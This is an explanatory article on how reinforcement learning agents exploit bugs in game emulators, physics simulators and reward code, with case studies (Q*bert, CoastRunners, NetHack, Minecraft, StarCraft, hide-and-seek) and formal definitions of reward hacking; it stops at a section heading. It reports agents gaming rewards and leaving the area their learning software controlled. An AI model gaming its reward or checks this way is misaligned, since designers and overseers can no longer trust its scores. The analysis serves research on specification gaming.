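# How game-playing reinforcement learning agents exploit bugs in emulators and physics simulators

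## Training an agent inside a game or a physics simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. Most of this training takes place inside other software, usually a video game or a simulated physical world, and agents have repeatedly found and exploited faults in that software. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert and used it to collect close to a million points. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that seekers in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Explaining either result takes some knowledge of what lies between an agent and its score.

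### The training loop

Training runs in discrete time steps. At each step, the environment (the game or simulator, together with the code that links it to the agent) is in some state, which is all the information that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which is usually less than the full state. In an Atari game, the observation is the picture on the screen, while the state also includes the contents of the console's memory. The agent then takes an action, such as pushing the joystick, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that is often zero.

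The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, about 1.7 million in the Q\*bert agent. An episode is one run from a reset to an ending, typically one full game. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, formalise this setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. Write $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ for the reward that this move earns. P is the environment's dynamics. Training tries to raise the expected return:

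$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here T is the step at which the episode ends. The policy chooses each action $a_t$ based on the observation at that step, and the dynamics determine each next state. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, since both the policy and the dynamics may involve chance. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, 100 points that arrive a hundred steps from now count for about 37. With γ = 1, J is the average score. Researchers commonly train with a discount and then report the undiscounted score. Machado and colleagues explain the mismatch by citing evidence that agents generally score higher when trained with a discount.

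Training changes only the policy π. The environment supplies the transition function P and the reward function R. The learner never gets a formula for either, only samples, one reward and one new observation at a time.

### The layers of an Atari setup

Researchers liked the games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, partly because, as Machado and colleagues put it, an independent party had developed them, which keeps them free of the experimenter's bias. It also means that nobody wrote them with learning algorithms in mind.

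The bottom layer is the **game program**, the code on the original cartridge. It reads the joystick, moves the figures, draws the screen and keeps the score. In Q\*bert, players score by changing cubes to their destination colour, defeating enemies and completing a level, according to the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the research versions of these games. The program passes a picture and the contents of 128 bytes of memory to the layers above, so a mistake in its scoring rules affects all of them.

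Researchers train agents on an **emulator** instead of a real console. The emulator, here an open-source program called Stella, reproduces the console's hardware so that the cartridge code runs on a modern computer. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how Stella takes an action, performs it in the game, and returns a frame of 160 by 210 pixels along with the memory contents. An emulator can run a game incorrectly even when the game's own code is correct. For example, some cartridges held more code than the console could address at once and switched between banks of it, by methods that varied by manufacturer. A 2021 entry in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* records a correction to the switching method for one cartridge type.

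The next layer is the **Arcade Learning Environment** (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) and which turns a game into a learning problem. ALE checks that the agent's action is one of 18 (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button), sends it to Stella, and extracts the score from what Stella returns. The reward is the change in score from one frame to the next. ALE also determines when the game is over and how many lives remain. Once an episode has ended, ALE stops emulating until it receives a separate reset command. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this rule prevents a player from restarting the game by pressing buttons.

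Games store their scores and lives in different places, so this layer needs some code for each game, and that code has had errors too. The release notes list fixes to the lives count in Gravitar and the end-of-game signal in ChopperCommand. Errors can also occur when the agent's actions are passed to the game. Until a release in May 2026, ALE's option for continuous joystick input turned a down-left push into the wrong action.

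The original console had no source of randomness, so the same start and the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of presses without using the screen. ALE adds randomness through "sticky actions", which Machado and colleagues recommended as a remedy. At each frame, with probability 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. The developers chose this value because it was the highest at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

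Between ALE and the learner sits a **wrapper**, a short piece of code that reshapes what passes in both directions. The Farama Foundation publishes one whose source is easy to follow:

1. At reset, it sends the "do nothing" action for a random number of frames, by default between 1 and 30, so that episodes begin from slightly different positions.
2. It repeats each action for four frames and adds up the rewards from those frames. At the console's sixty frames a second, that leaves the agent fifteen decisions per second of play.
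3. It merges the last two frames into one picture, because many Atari games draw an object only on alternate frames.
4. It shrinks the picture to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and passes that on, together with the summed reward and a signal for the end of the episode.

Wrappers differ in how they define rewards and episodes. By default, the Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, ends the episode for the learner whenever the player loses a life. It also replaces each reward with its sign, so a 10-point event and a 1,000-point event both give a reward of 1. The Farama wrapper does neither by default, so two agents trained on Q\*bert may have had different reward functions and different definitions of an episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the raw rewards and let each episode run through all the player's lives, so that the agent could learn strategies that span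 several lives.

Episodes also need a maximum length. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games, including Breakout, that stay frozen until the player presses a button, so an agent that never presses it gets no reward and never finishes the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cut episodes off at 25,000 steps. A cutoff also limits how much an agent can collect from a reward it can trigger repeatedly. For years a separate wrapper enforced the limit in the standard software, but ALE has done so itself since 2022.

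Mistakes in a wrapper are easy to make. For example, if the underlying environment already repeats each action four times and the wrapper does the same, every decision lasts sixteen frames. The Farama code raises an error at start-up to prevent this.

At the top is the **learner**, which consists of the neural network and the algorithm that adjusts it. It usually receives the last four processed pictures as a stack, because a single still image does not show which way a ball is moving. It sends back the number of an action. The deep Q-network, or DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of these games, estimates for each action the discounted sum of rewards that will follow. After an action it moves that estimate toward

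$$r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} q(o_{t+1}, a),$$

which is the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the best action available next. Evolution strategies, the method behind the Q\*bert result, skip these step-by-step estimates and compare the total scores of many slightly different networks over whole episodes.

A bug in the learner mostly produces an agent that learns badly, but a bug in any of the four lower layers becomes part of the game the agent is learning.

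### The layers of a physics setup

In a physics simulator, the designer describes a world and a physics engine computes how it moves. Unlike an emulator, it doesn't run a game cartridge or imitate old hardware. Most of the cases here use the engine MuJoCo, which Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012.

The world description lists rigid bodies, with their shapes and masses, and the joints that connect them. A hinge at the knee of a simulated robot lets the shin swing around one axis. A box on the floor has no joint, so it can slide or tumble. Motors act on some of the joints. The state is a list of positions and velocities.

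The **engine** advances that state in small time steps, typically a few thousandths of a second each. In every step it adds up the forces on the bodies: gravity, motors, friction, and the contact forces that keep touching bodies from passing through each other. For a single body of mass $m$ under a total force $f$, the update over a step of length $h$ is, in a common scheme,

$$v' = v + h\,\frac{f}{m}, \qquad x' = x + h\,v'$$

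where $v$ is velocity and $x$ is position. Joints complicate the arithmetic, but the principle stays the same. Contact forces are the delicate part, because the engine looks for touching bodies only at these separate instants, and a poor choice of force can leave a body with speed it should not have or push it into a wall.

Around the engine sits the **task code**, which does for a physics world what ALE does for a cartridge. It converts the policy's outputs into forces, selects what the agent observes, computes the reward and decides when an episode ends. Take the common benchmark in which a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as it can. A typical reward for one decision is

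$$R = \frac{x' - x}{\Delta t} - c\,\lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is now the humanoid's forward position, $\Delta t$ the time between decisions, $a$ the vector of motor commands and $c$ a small constant. The agent earns its forward speed, less a charge for effort. The usual version of the task also ends the episode when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give two reasons for that rule: it saves computing time, and it stops the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the value of the good steps before it.

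Baker and colleagues wrote task code of this kind for hide-and-seek. Their agents are spheres that move by applying a force to themselves along either axis of the floor, and they can grab or lock nearby objects. For most of each 240-step episode, the hiders receive +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The researchers had to specify many details that the physical world determines when children play, such as when an agent can push itself along and how far away a box can be when an agent grabs it.

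An error can be in the world description (such as a wall with a gap), the engine, the task code, or a wrapper added for frame skipping or a time limit. People who train agents in physics simulators have often written much of the environment themselves, whereas the Atari researchers used existing games.

### Why agents train in simulation, and what they are not told

The first reason is speed. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, while Bellemare and colleagues report emulation at up to 6,000. The usual training run of 200 million frames is about 38 days of continuous play on a console, but emulation alone would take a little over nine hours at full speed. Physics simulations gain even more from running many copies in parallel. In hide-and-seek, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach the fourth of their six stages of strategy, and Baker and colleagues ran them in 34 hours,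 or more than a thousand games per second.

Simulators are also easy to reset. A simulated humanoid that falls over is back on its feet at the start of the next episode, whereas a real one needs somebody to pick it up. ALE can save the exact state of a game and restore it later. Training in a simulator is also safer. Early in training an agent acts more or less at random, which uses only computing time in a simulator but can wreck a real robot or injure the person next to it.

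But the agent trains only on what the programmers implemented. Dharna and colleagues describe learning environments as simplified implementations of the tasks they represent, with physics, rules and interfaces that cover only what the designers anticipated and chose to enforce. A person playing Q\*bert may have read the manual, has probably played other games, and can tell a malfunction from a clever move. The learner in the setups above gets pictures or lists of positions, a number at each step, and a signal when the episode ends, but no list of legitimate behaviours.

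The DQN update takes only the reward and the next observation from the environment, and neither shows whether the designer intended the step that produced it. Similarly, the P in J(π) is the dynamics of the software as it actually runs, including its faults. If a fault opens a route to a higher return, a policy that takes that route has a higher J. Dharna and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning algorithms do not differentiate between engaging with a simulation and exploiting artefacts of the wrapper around it. To rule out a behaviour, a designer has to lower the reward, end the episode earlier or change the dynamics in one of the layers, which requires having thought of the behaviour or watched an agent do it.

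## What it means for a reward to be correctly computed

When an agent earns a high return in a way nobody wanted, the obvious suspect is the reward function. Often that suspicion is right. In the Q\*bert case, though, the reward was the game's own score, the surrounding code passed the score on accurately, and a high score is a reasonable thing to want from an agent that plays an arcade game. The fault was somewhere else. Three questions help to locate it:

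1. Does the reward code return what its specification says, for the state the environment is in? If it does, the reward is correctly computed.
2. Does the specification capture what the designer wanted?
3. Does the environment move from state to state as the designer believed it would?

The specification is the rule a designer has in mind before writing any code, such as "50 points for finding the Oracle". Any one of the three answers can be no while the other two are yes.

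### A specification that misses the aim

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score averaged about 20% above that of human players and was higher than any player could earn by completing the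 course normally.

The reward code returned the game's score, as specified, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the game malfunctioned. The mistake was to treat the score as a measure of how well the boat raced. There was no bug to fix, so to stop the boat from circling, the researchers would have had to reward something else, such as its finishing position.

Accounts differ on where this reward came from. DeepMind (2020) describes it as a shaping reward, an extra reward that researchers add to guide an agent toward the real goal. OpenAI says the points for targets were the game's own scoring rule. OpenAI ran the experiment, so its account is the better evidence. Its account also makes the case a little more instructive, because the researchers adopted someone else's scoring rule after guessing what it measured.

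### A detector that pays for the wrong event

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game played by typing commands. Its research version, the NetHack Learning Environment, includes an "Oracle task" in which the agent receives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and nothing otherwise. An agent can learn very little from such a rare reward, so Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward in *Motif*. To create it, they showed pairs of the game's on-screen messages to the language model Llama 2, asked it which message was the better sign, and trained a network to predict its preferences. Agents trained on both rewards completed the Oracle task about 30% of the time, though Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%. No one had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

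The researchers found that the agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill it and eat the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters with false, changing appearances. The agent then stood near another monster without attacking it, even if it attacked, until it happened to look like the Oracle. The environment registered an Oracle next to the agent and gave it the 50 points.

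Hallucination is an ordinary rule of NetHack, so the dynamics were as intended, and finding the Oracle is a sensible task. The error was in the reward code, which checked whether a nearby character *appeared* to be the Oracle. That is equivalent to checking for the Oracle only while the player's character is not hallucinating. This is a detector error, meaning that the code that checks for a rewarded event reports one that never happened. The formal setup in *Motif* shows how this error can arise, because it defines the reward as a function of the observation, while the specification is about the state.

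Klissarov and colleagues then wrote a corrected task, "oracle-sober", which counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Their method still solved this task, but less often. They also found that the detector error did not always lead to the exploit. Agents trained on the 50 points alone never discovered it, and when the researchers reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the agents went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle.

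The agent changed what its character perceived, by a move the game allows, and the reward code read from those perceptions. In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro calls this wireheading, which usually means an agent taking control of its own reward channel. That term seems too strong, since the agent never touched the reward code. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) keeps the Oracle task among its benchmarks while acknowledging that earlier agents had solved it by reward hacking. A success rate on this task therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the check produced it.

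The second example, from Minecraft, is messier. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), from a team at OpenAI, describes a network that first learned to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires collecting and crafting a long sequence of other items, and the agent earned a reward for each item it obtained in that sequence.

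Dharna and colleagues report that the agent found a way to collect some of those rewards without crafting. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory even though the player has not crafted it or used any materials. The player cannot use the item and the game does not log a crafting event, but the reward code counted the item as obtained.

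Here both the game and the detector were at fault, since Minecraft displayed an item the player did not have. The glitch earned the agent a reward only because the reward code used the displayed inventory to determine whether the player had the item. A check on crafting events would not have given the reward.

The glitch's mechanism is specific enough to believe, but how much it harmed learning is uncertain. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected it was the main reason why training that started directly from the general imitation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that reinforcement learning from that same model got as far as mining iron ore and crafting furnaces, and an agent cannot mine iron ore without a working pickaxe. The paper attributes the stall at the next item, an iron ingot, to the low chance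 that the imitation model would smelt one unprompted. The two accounts may concern different training runs.

### The same reward under two sets of dynamics

In the remaining failure, the reward code is right and the specification is sensible, but the environment does something its designer did not intend. Let P be the software's actual dynamics and P\* the dynamics the designer believed it had, with the same reward function R in both. The expected return of a policy π is $J_P(\pi)$ under P and $J_{P^*}(\pi)$ under P\*. A bug exploit is a policy for which $J_P(\pi)$ is high and $J_{P^*}(\pi)$ is low.

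"High" and "low" need a yardstick. Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a convenient one for a neighbouring problem: it judges a policy against a base policy, such as typical human driving in a driving task. With ordinary competent play as the base policy $\pi_0$, the definition becomes

$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi_0) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{P^*}(\pi) < J_{P^*}(\pi_0).$$

Take a made-up platform game that pays 10 points for every coin the player collects. An agent that plays through the levels picks up a coin about every five steps, or 2 points a step on average. A coin should vanish on collection, but in one corner of one level the programmer forgot to remove it, so an agent that stays there collects the same coin at every step, for 10 points a step. An episode lasts 25,000 steps. Leaving out the walk to the corner, the returns without discounting are:

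| Policy | Return under P | Return under P\* |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes levels throughout | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Stays in the corner throughout | 250,000 | 10 |
| Finishes levels for 24,000 steps, then stays in the corner | 58,000 | 48,010 |

The reward code is correct in every row, because it pays 10 points per coin collected and under P the agent collects a coin at each step. Training has access only to the middle column, where the corner earns five times as many points as playing the game. The gap between the columns shows how much of a policy's score depends on the fault. The policy in the last row plays the game as intended for 96% of the episode and still meets the definition, but only 9,990 of its 58,000 points depend on the fault.

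The table also suggests a test, which is to patch the game and rerun the same policy without further training. A policy that never visits the corner plays and scores exactly as before, while the corner policy falls to 10 points.

The definition has to specify which return it uses, because exploiting a bug can raise the reported score while lowering the return an agent trains on. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 2 points a step is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, and a stream of 10 is worth 1,000. If the corner is *d* steps away and there are no coins on the route, going there is worth $0.99^d \times 1{,}000$, which exceeds 200 only when *d* is 160 or less. The trip raises the total score at any distance below 20,000 steps. A fault 1,000 steps away would raise the score from 50,000 to 240,000, but going there would have a discounted return of only about 0.04 points.

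A harder problem is that nobody writes P\* down. It consists of a designer's beliefs, which can be wrong even when the software is fine. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Batra and colleagues with a simulated humanoid, in which the researchers had removed the rule that ends an episode after a fall. Their method searched for gaits covering every possible share of time that each foot spends on the ground. They assumed that a share near zero was impossible, since a walker has to step on something. The humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along using its hips, torso and hands, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to bugs in the hand-written physics engine, but they name none, and the only failure they describe is the mistaken assumption about how a body can move. If any gap between P and P\* counted, every surprise would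 be a bug exploit, so the definition must also require that the gap come from a fault in the implementation. That condition can be hard to apply in a physics sandbox with no written rules.

### Moving the fault from the dynamics into the reward

Whether the coin game has faulty dynamics or a faulty reward depends on what counts as its state.

Suppose the state records which coins are on the screen, but a bug leaves a coin in that record after the agent takes it. At the next step the agent is touching a coin that is present in the state, and the specification awards 10 points for that. The reward is computed correctly, and the error is in the dynamics, which should have removed the coin.

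Now suppose the state records which coins the player has already collected. After the first step in the corner, the coin is marked as collected and stays marked for the rest of the episode, as the designer believed it would. The specification awards 10 points for a coin the player has not collected before, but the code keeps awarding 10 points for one the player already has. With the state described this way, the dynamics are right and the reward is wrong.

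The software is the same in both cases, as are the button presses and the 250,000 points. Only the choice of variables differs.

The same question arises with Atari games, where the reward is the change in a score that the console keeps in its memory. If the state includes the score, a mistake in a game's scoring rule is a fault in how the environment updates the state, and the reward is still correctly computed as the change in score. If the state includes only the characters and objects on the screen, the scoring rule is the reward function, and the same mistake is a reward error. The first description fits the research setup better, because researchers specified the reward as the change in score and did not write the game.

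The relabelling works for the coin because the fault affects only the points. But a fault that lets a body pass through a wall changes where the body is and what it can do next, and no description that tracks positions can make those dynamics correct.

### Exploiting the objective or exploiting the environment

Dharna and colleagues instead divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent maximises it through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but misses the underlying goal. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. They say researchers usually deal with the first by changing the reward, and with the second by fixing bugs or enforcing constraints that had been left implicit. They concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because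 rewards and environmental constraints together specify the task.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In one version, agents earned reward for damaging an enemy's hit points or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regrow their shields over time, so the agents avoided killing them, let the shields recover and then damaged the shields again. Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting the objective.

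In another experiment on the same benchmark, without shaping rewards, returns rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought competently for them. The benchmark's designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could not take over, and Dharna and colleagues class the case as exploiting the environment. They add that they would have classed the same behaviour as exploiting the reward function if the designers had instead penalised the agents whenever the built-in player took over.

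Classifying exploits by how they are repaired is awkward because the label depends on a decision somebody made afterwards, even though the agents did the same thing for the same reason whichever repair was chosen. Nearly every exploit can be repaired in more than one way. The benchmark's designers could have switched off shield regeneration, which would have turned an objective exploit into an environment exploit, although the shields had behaved exactly as StarCraft's rules prescribe.

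The three questions have more consistent answers here. The designers believed that the learning agents controlled their units for the whole battle, but the software didn't work that way at the edge of the map. The failure was therefore in the dynamics, whichever repair the designers chose. With the shields, the dynamics were StarCraft's own, but "damage dealt" was a poor proxy for defeating the enemy, so the failure was in the specification.

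An early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek is harder to classify. The playground had no outer boundary, and the hiders, who get a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues file the case under the environment because the repair changed both the environment and the reward, though they grant that it could easily have gone under the objective. By the three questions it looks more like a failure of specification. The researchers had made the plane endless, and the hiders were out of sight, as the reward required. The reward left out the rule that hiders stay in the playground, which children find too obvious to state. Someone who thinks the researchers had pictured a bounded playground could reasonably answer that the dynamics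 failed, and the published account does not make clear what they pictured.

The two-way division also has no separate category for detector errors. Dharna and colleagues call the NetHack hallucination a familiar kind of reward hacking, which groups it with CoastRunners. But fixing NetHack's Oracle task took one more condition in a check and left the goal unchanged, while fixing CoastRunners required deciding again what to reward.

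*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a *reward function*, but lists exploiting environmental bugs as one of its six categories, alongside specification gaming and reward tampering. Giving bugs their own category makes sense, but the definition doesn't cover them because the flaw is in the environment, not the reward function.

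### Which formal definitions cover faulty dynamics

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They fix one environment, with one transition rule, and compare two reward functions in it, typically a proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

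where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two reward functions. In words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point in truth. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks them the other way, 1 to 2. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, and the pair is unhackable. The definition is demanding. Once every stochastic policy is allowed, the only unhackable pairs are trivial ones, in which one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically.

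The definition by Skalse and colleagues does not cover faulty dynamics. In a bug exploit, the reward the agent receives and the intended reward are the same function R. With a single transition rule, $J_1$ and $J_2$ are then equal for every policy, so no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other, and the reward counts as unhackable however buggy the game is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This condition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, but it also can't be met when the two rewards are identical.

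Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, come closer, and they mention software bugs explicitly as a cause. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process has a true reward $\dot R$ for each state and a corruption function C that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

One example from Everitt and colleagues is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C maps every true reward to the maximum in the shower state and leaves the reward unchanged in ordinary states. The NetHack case also fits this model, since the true reward next to a monster that merely looks like the Oracle is zero but the observed reward is 50 points. Everitt and colleagues model CoastRunners in the same way, with a true reward that depends on the boat's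 finishing position or time and a corruption function that raises the observed reward in the lagoon. Their framework therefore covers both detector errors and poor specifications, but does not distinguish between them. It too has a single transition function and no P\* to compare it with.

Either framework can represent a dynamics fault if modellers rewrite the true reward. In the coin game, they can keep the actual dynamics P and let the true reward pay 10 points for the first collection of a coin and nothing for repeats. Staying in the corner then raises the paid return from 50,000 to 250,000 but lowers the true return from 50,000 to 10, so the pair of rewards is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, C turns a 0 into a 10 at every repeated collection. The state must record the earlier collection, but modellers can enlarge the state to do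 this. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that a reward function could in principle forbid an agent from any tampering with its own reward signal if the state captured the effects of tampering, so they call the line between tampering and other reward hacking "somewhat imprecise".

To write that true reward, somebody must mark every transition at which the software departs from the intended game, so the reward function ends up containing a list of known bugs. This approach also points toward the wrong repair, because "ten points per coin" was a good rule and will be again once the game removes collected coins. Comparing P with P\* under one R separates the judgement about the rule from the judgement about the software.

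Neither formulation gives the learner a way to tell the difference. Everitt and colleagues prove this for rewards. If the true reward and the corruption could be anything, then every world has a mirror world with the opposite true reward and the same observed rewards. A policy that does well in one does correspondingly badly in the other. So the worst-case regret of any policy, meaning the most it can fall short of the best policy for the world it is in, is at least half that of the worst possible policy. A robot that suspects the reward it gets in the shower has just as much reason to suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes.

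Nearly the same argument applies to dynamics. Two coin games could have identical code, even though one programmer forgot to remove the coin in the corner and the other put an inexhaustible coin there as a secret bonus. The games would have the same P and R, give the agent the same samples, and differ only in P\*.

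## A scoring bug in Q\*bert found by evolution strategies

The manual for the Atari 2600 cartridge, Parker Brothers' *Q\*bert* (1983), comes fairly close to a transition rule for the game's intended dynamics, which nobody wrote down in that form. The player hops a character called Q\*bert around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and when every cube has the destination colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. The player has four lives and loses one by hopping off the pyramid or colliding with a red ball, a purple ball or Coily, a snake that chases Q\*bert.

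Turning a cube to its destination colour earns 25 points. Catching the green ball earns 100, catching Sam, a character who changes the cubes back, earns 300, and luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500. Completing a round earns a bonus of 3,100. According to Arcade History's *Q\*bert*, the pyramid on the home console has six rows, one fewer than in the arcade, which makes 21 cubes. An ordinary early round is therefore worth 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, mostly from the bonus, plus any points from the green ball, Sam and Coily. The player also gains an extra life after the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that.

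### Searching with whole episodes

OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the method as guessing and checking: about a million numbers (the parameters of the network) go into a black box, and one number (the total reward) comes out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether OpenAI's results depended on its particular algorithm, so they tried a much simpler one from the 1970s. This canonical evolution strategy starts from random parameters and repeats the following steps:

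1. Take the current parameter vector θ, about 1.7 million numbers.
2. Make 798 copies and add random noise to every parameter in each. Copy $i$ becomes $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes.
3. Let each copy play one whole episode and record its score.
4. Sort the copies by score and keep the noise vectors of the best 50.
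5. Add a weighted average of those 50 vectors to θ.

In symbols, with $\epsilon_1$ now the noise of the best copy, $\epsilon_2$ that of the second best, and so on,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}(\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}.$$

The best copy gets a weight of about 8.2%, the tenth about 3.4% and the fiftieth about 0.02%. The weights depend only on the order of the scores, so a copy that comes first with a million points gets the same weight as one that comes first with 9,000. A single unusually high score therefore cannot move the policy far in one iteration.

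Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In each iteration, one processor tested the current policy and the other 399 played two episodes each, for a total of 798. Chrabaszcz and colleagues label these runs "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time.

They tested eight games, from Pong and Breakout, which they considered simple, to Q\*bert and Alien. They ran the canonical strategy and their own reimplementation of OpenAI's three times each per game, and played 30 evaluation episodes with the final policy of each run. Each episode began with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30, after which the network always took the action it rated highest.

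### One policy with two very different scores

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the 30 evaluation scores in Q\*bert. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved the early policies after two hours on 400 processors or after a billion frames, whichever came first. They ordered the three runs by score for each setting, so the scores in a row may come from different runs.

| Run, by mean score | Canonical, early | Canonical, final | OpenAI's, final |
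|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Lowest | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The policy with a mean score of 263,242 found the bug. It completes the first pyramid and then jumps from cube to cube in a way that looked random to the researchers. The cubes blink, the second round does not start, and the score climbs quickly, reaching nearly a million points by the episode's limit of 25,000 steps. The researchers wrote that they did not know why. The same network got a low score in 22 of the 30 evaluations, which differed only in their starting conditions.

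The mean and standard deviation fit that description closely. Suppose that 8 evaluations scored $H$ and the other 22 scored $L$. Then

$$\frac{8H + 22L}{30} = 263{,}242, \qquad (H - L)\sqrt{\frac{8}{30}\cdot\frac{22}{30}} = 433{,}050.$$

The second equation gives a gap of about 979,000 points, and substituting that into the first gives $H$ ≈ 981,000 and $L$ ≈ 2,100. If scores varied within the two groups, the estimate of $L$ would rise a little. For example, if the low scores averaged 3,000, the high ones would average about 979,000.

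This calculation assumes that the reported standard deviation was computed by dividing by 30, not 29, and the middle run confirms this. Every award in the manual is a multiple of 25 points. With 30 scores that are multiples of 25, a result of 16,673.3 ± 6.2 requires 28 evaluations at 16,675 and two at 16,650. Dividing by 29 would have given a standard deviation of 6.3.

In its low-scoring episodes, the bug-exploiting policy averaged 2,000 or 3,000 points, less than the 3,625 for finishing one pyramid, so it probably usually lost its lives before reaching the place where the bug occurs. No episode scored near the mean of 263,242, and the median is in the low-scoring group. The best policy from OpenAI's method scored a steady 12,775 and beat the bug-exploiting policy in 22 of 30 evaluations.

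Most of the other Q\*bert policies each got the same score in all 30 evaluations. That would have been very unlikely with sticky actions, so the researchers almost certainly ran the game without them. In that case, the evaluations differed only in the number of "do nothing" actions at the start, and that number determined whether this policy reached the bug.

The update rule helps explain why training did not remove this unreliability. Each update uses only the best 50 of the 798 perturbed copies of the policy. If the copies triggered the bug as often as the final policy did, about 213 of them would do so in each iteration. They are presumably less reliable than the policy itself, but even a success rate of 1 in 15 would fill the 50 places, and the failures would then have no effect on the update. A copy that triggers the bug from more starting positions is more likely to get a place, so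 there is some pressure toward reliability, but it is weak because each copy plays only once.

### Why the second round does not start

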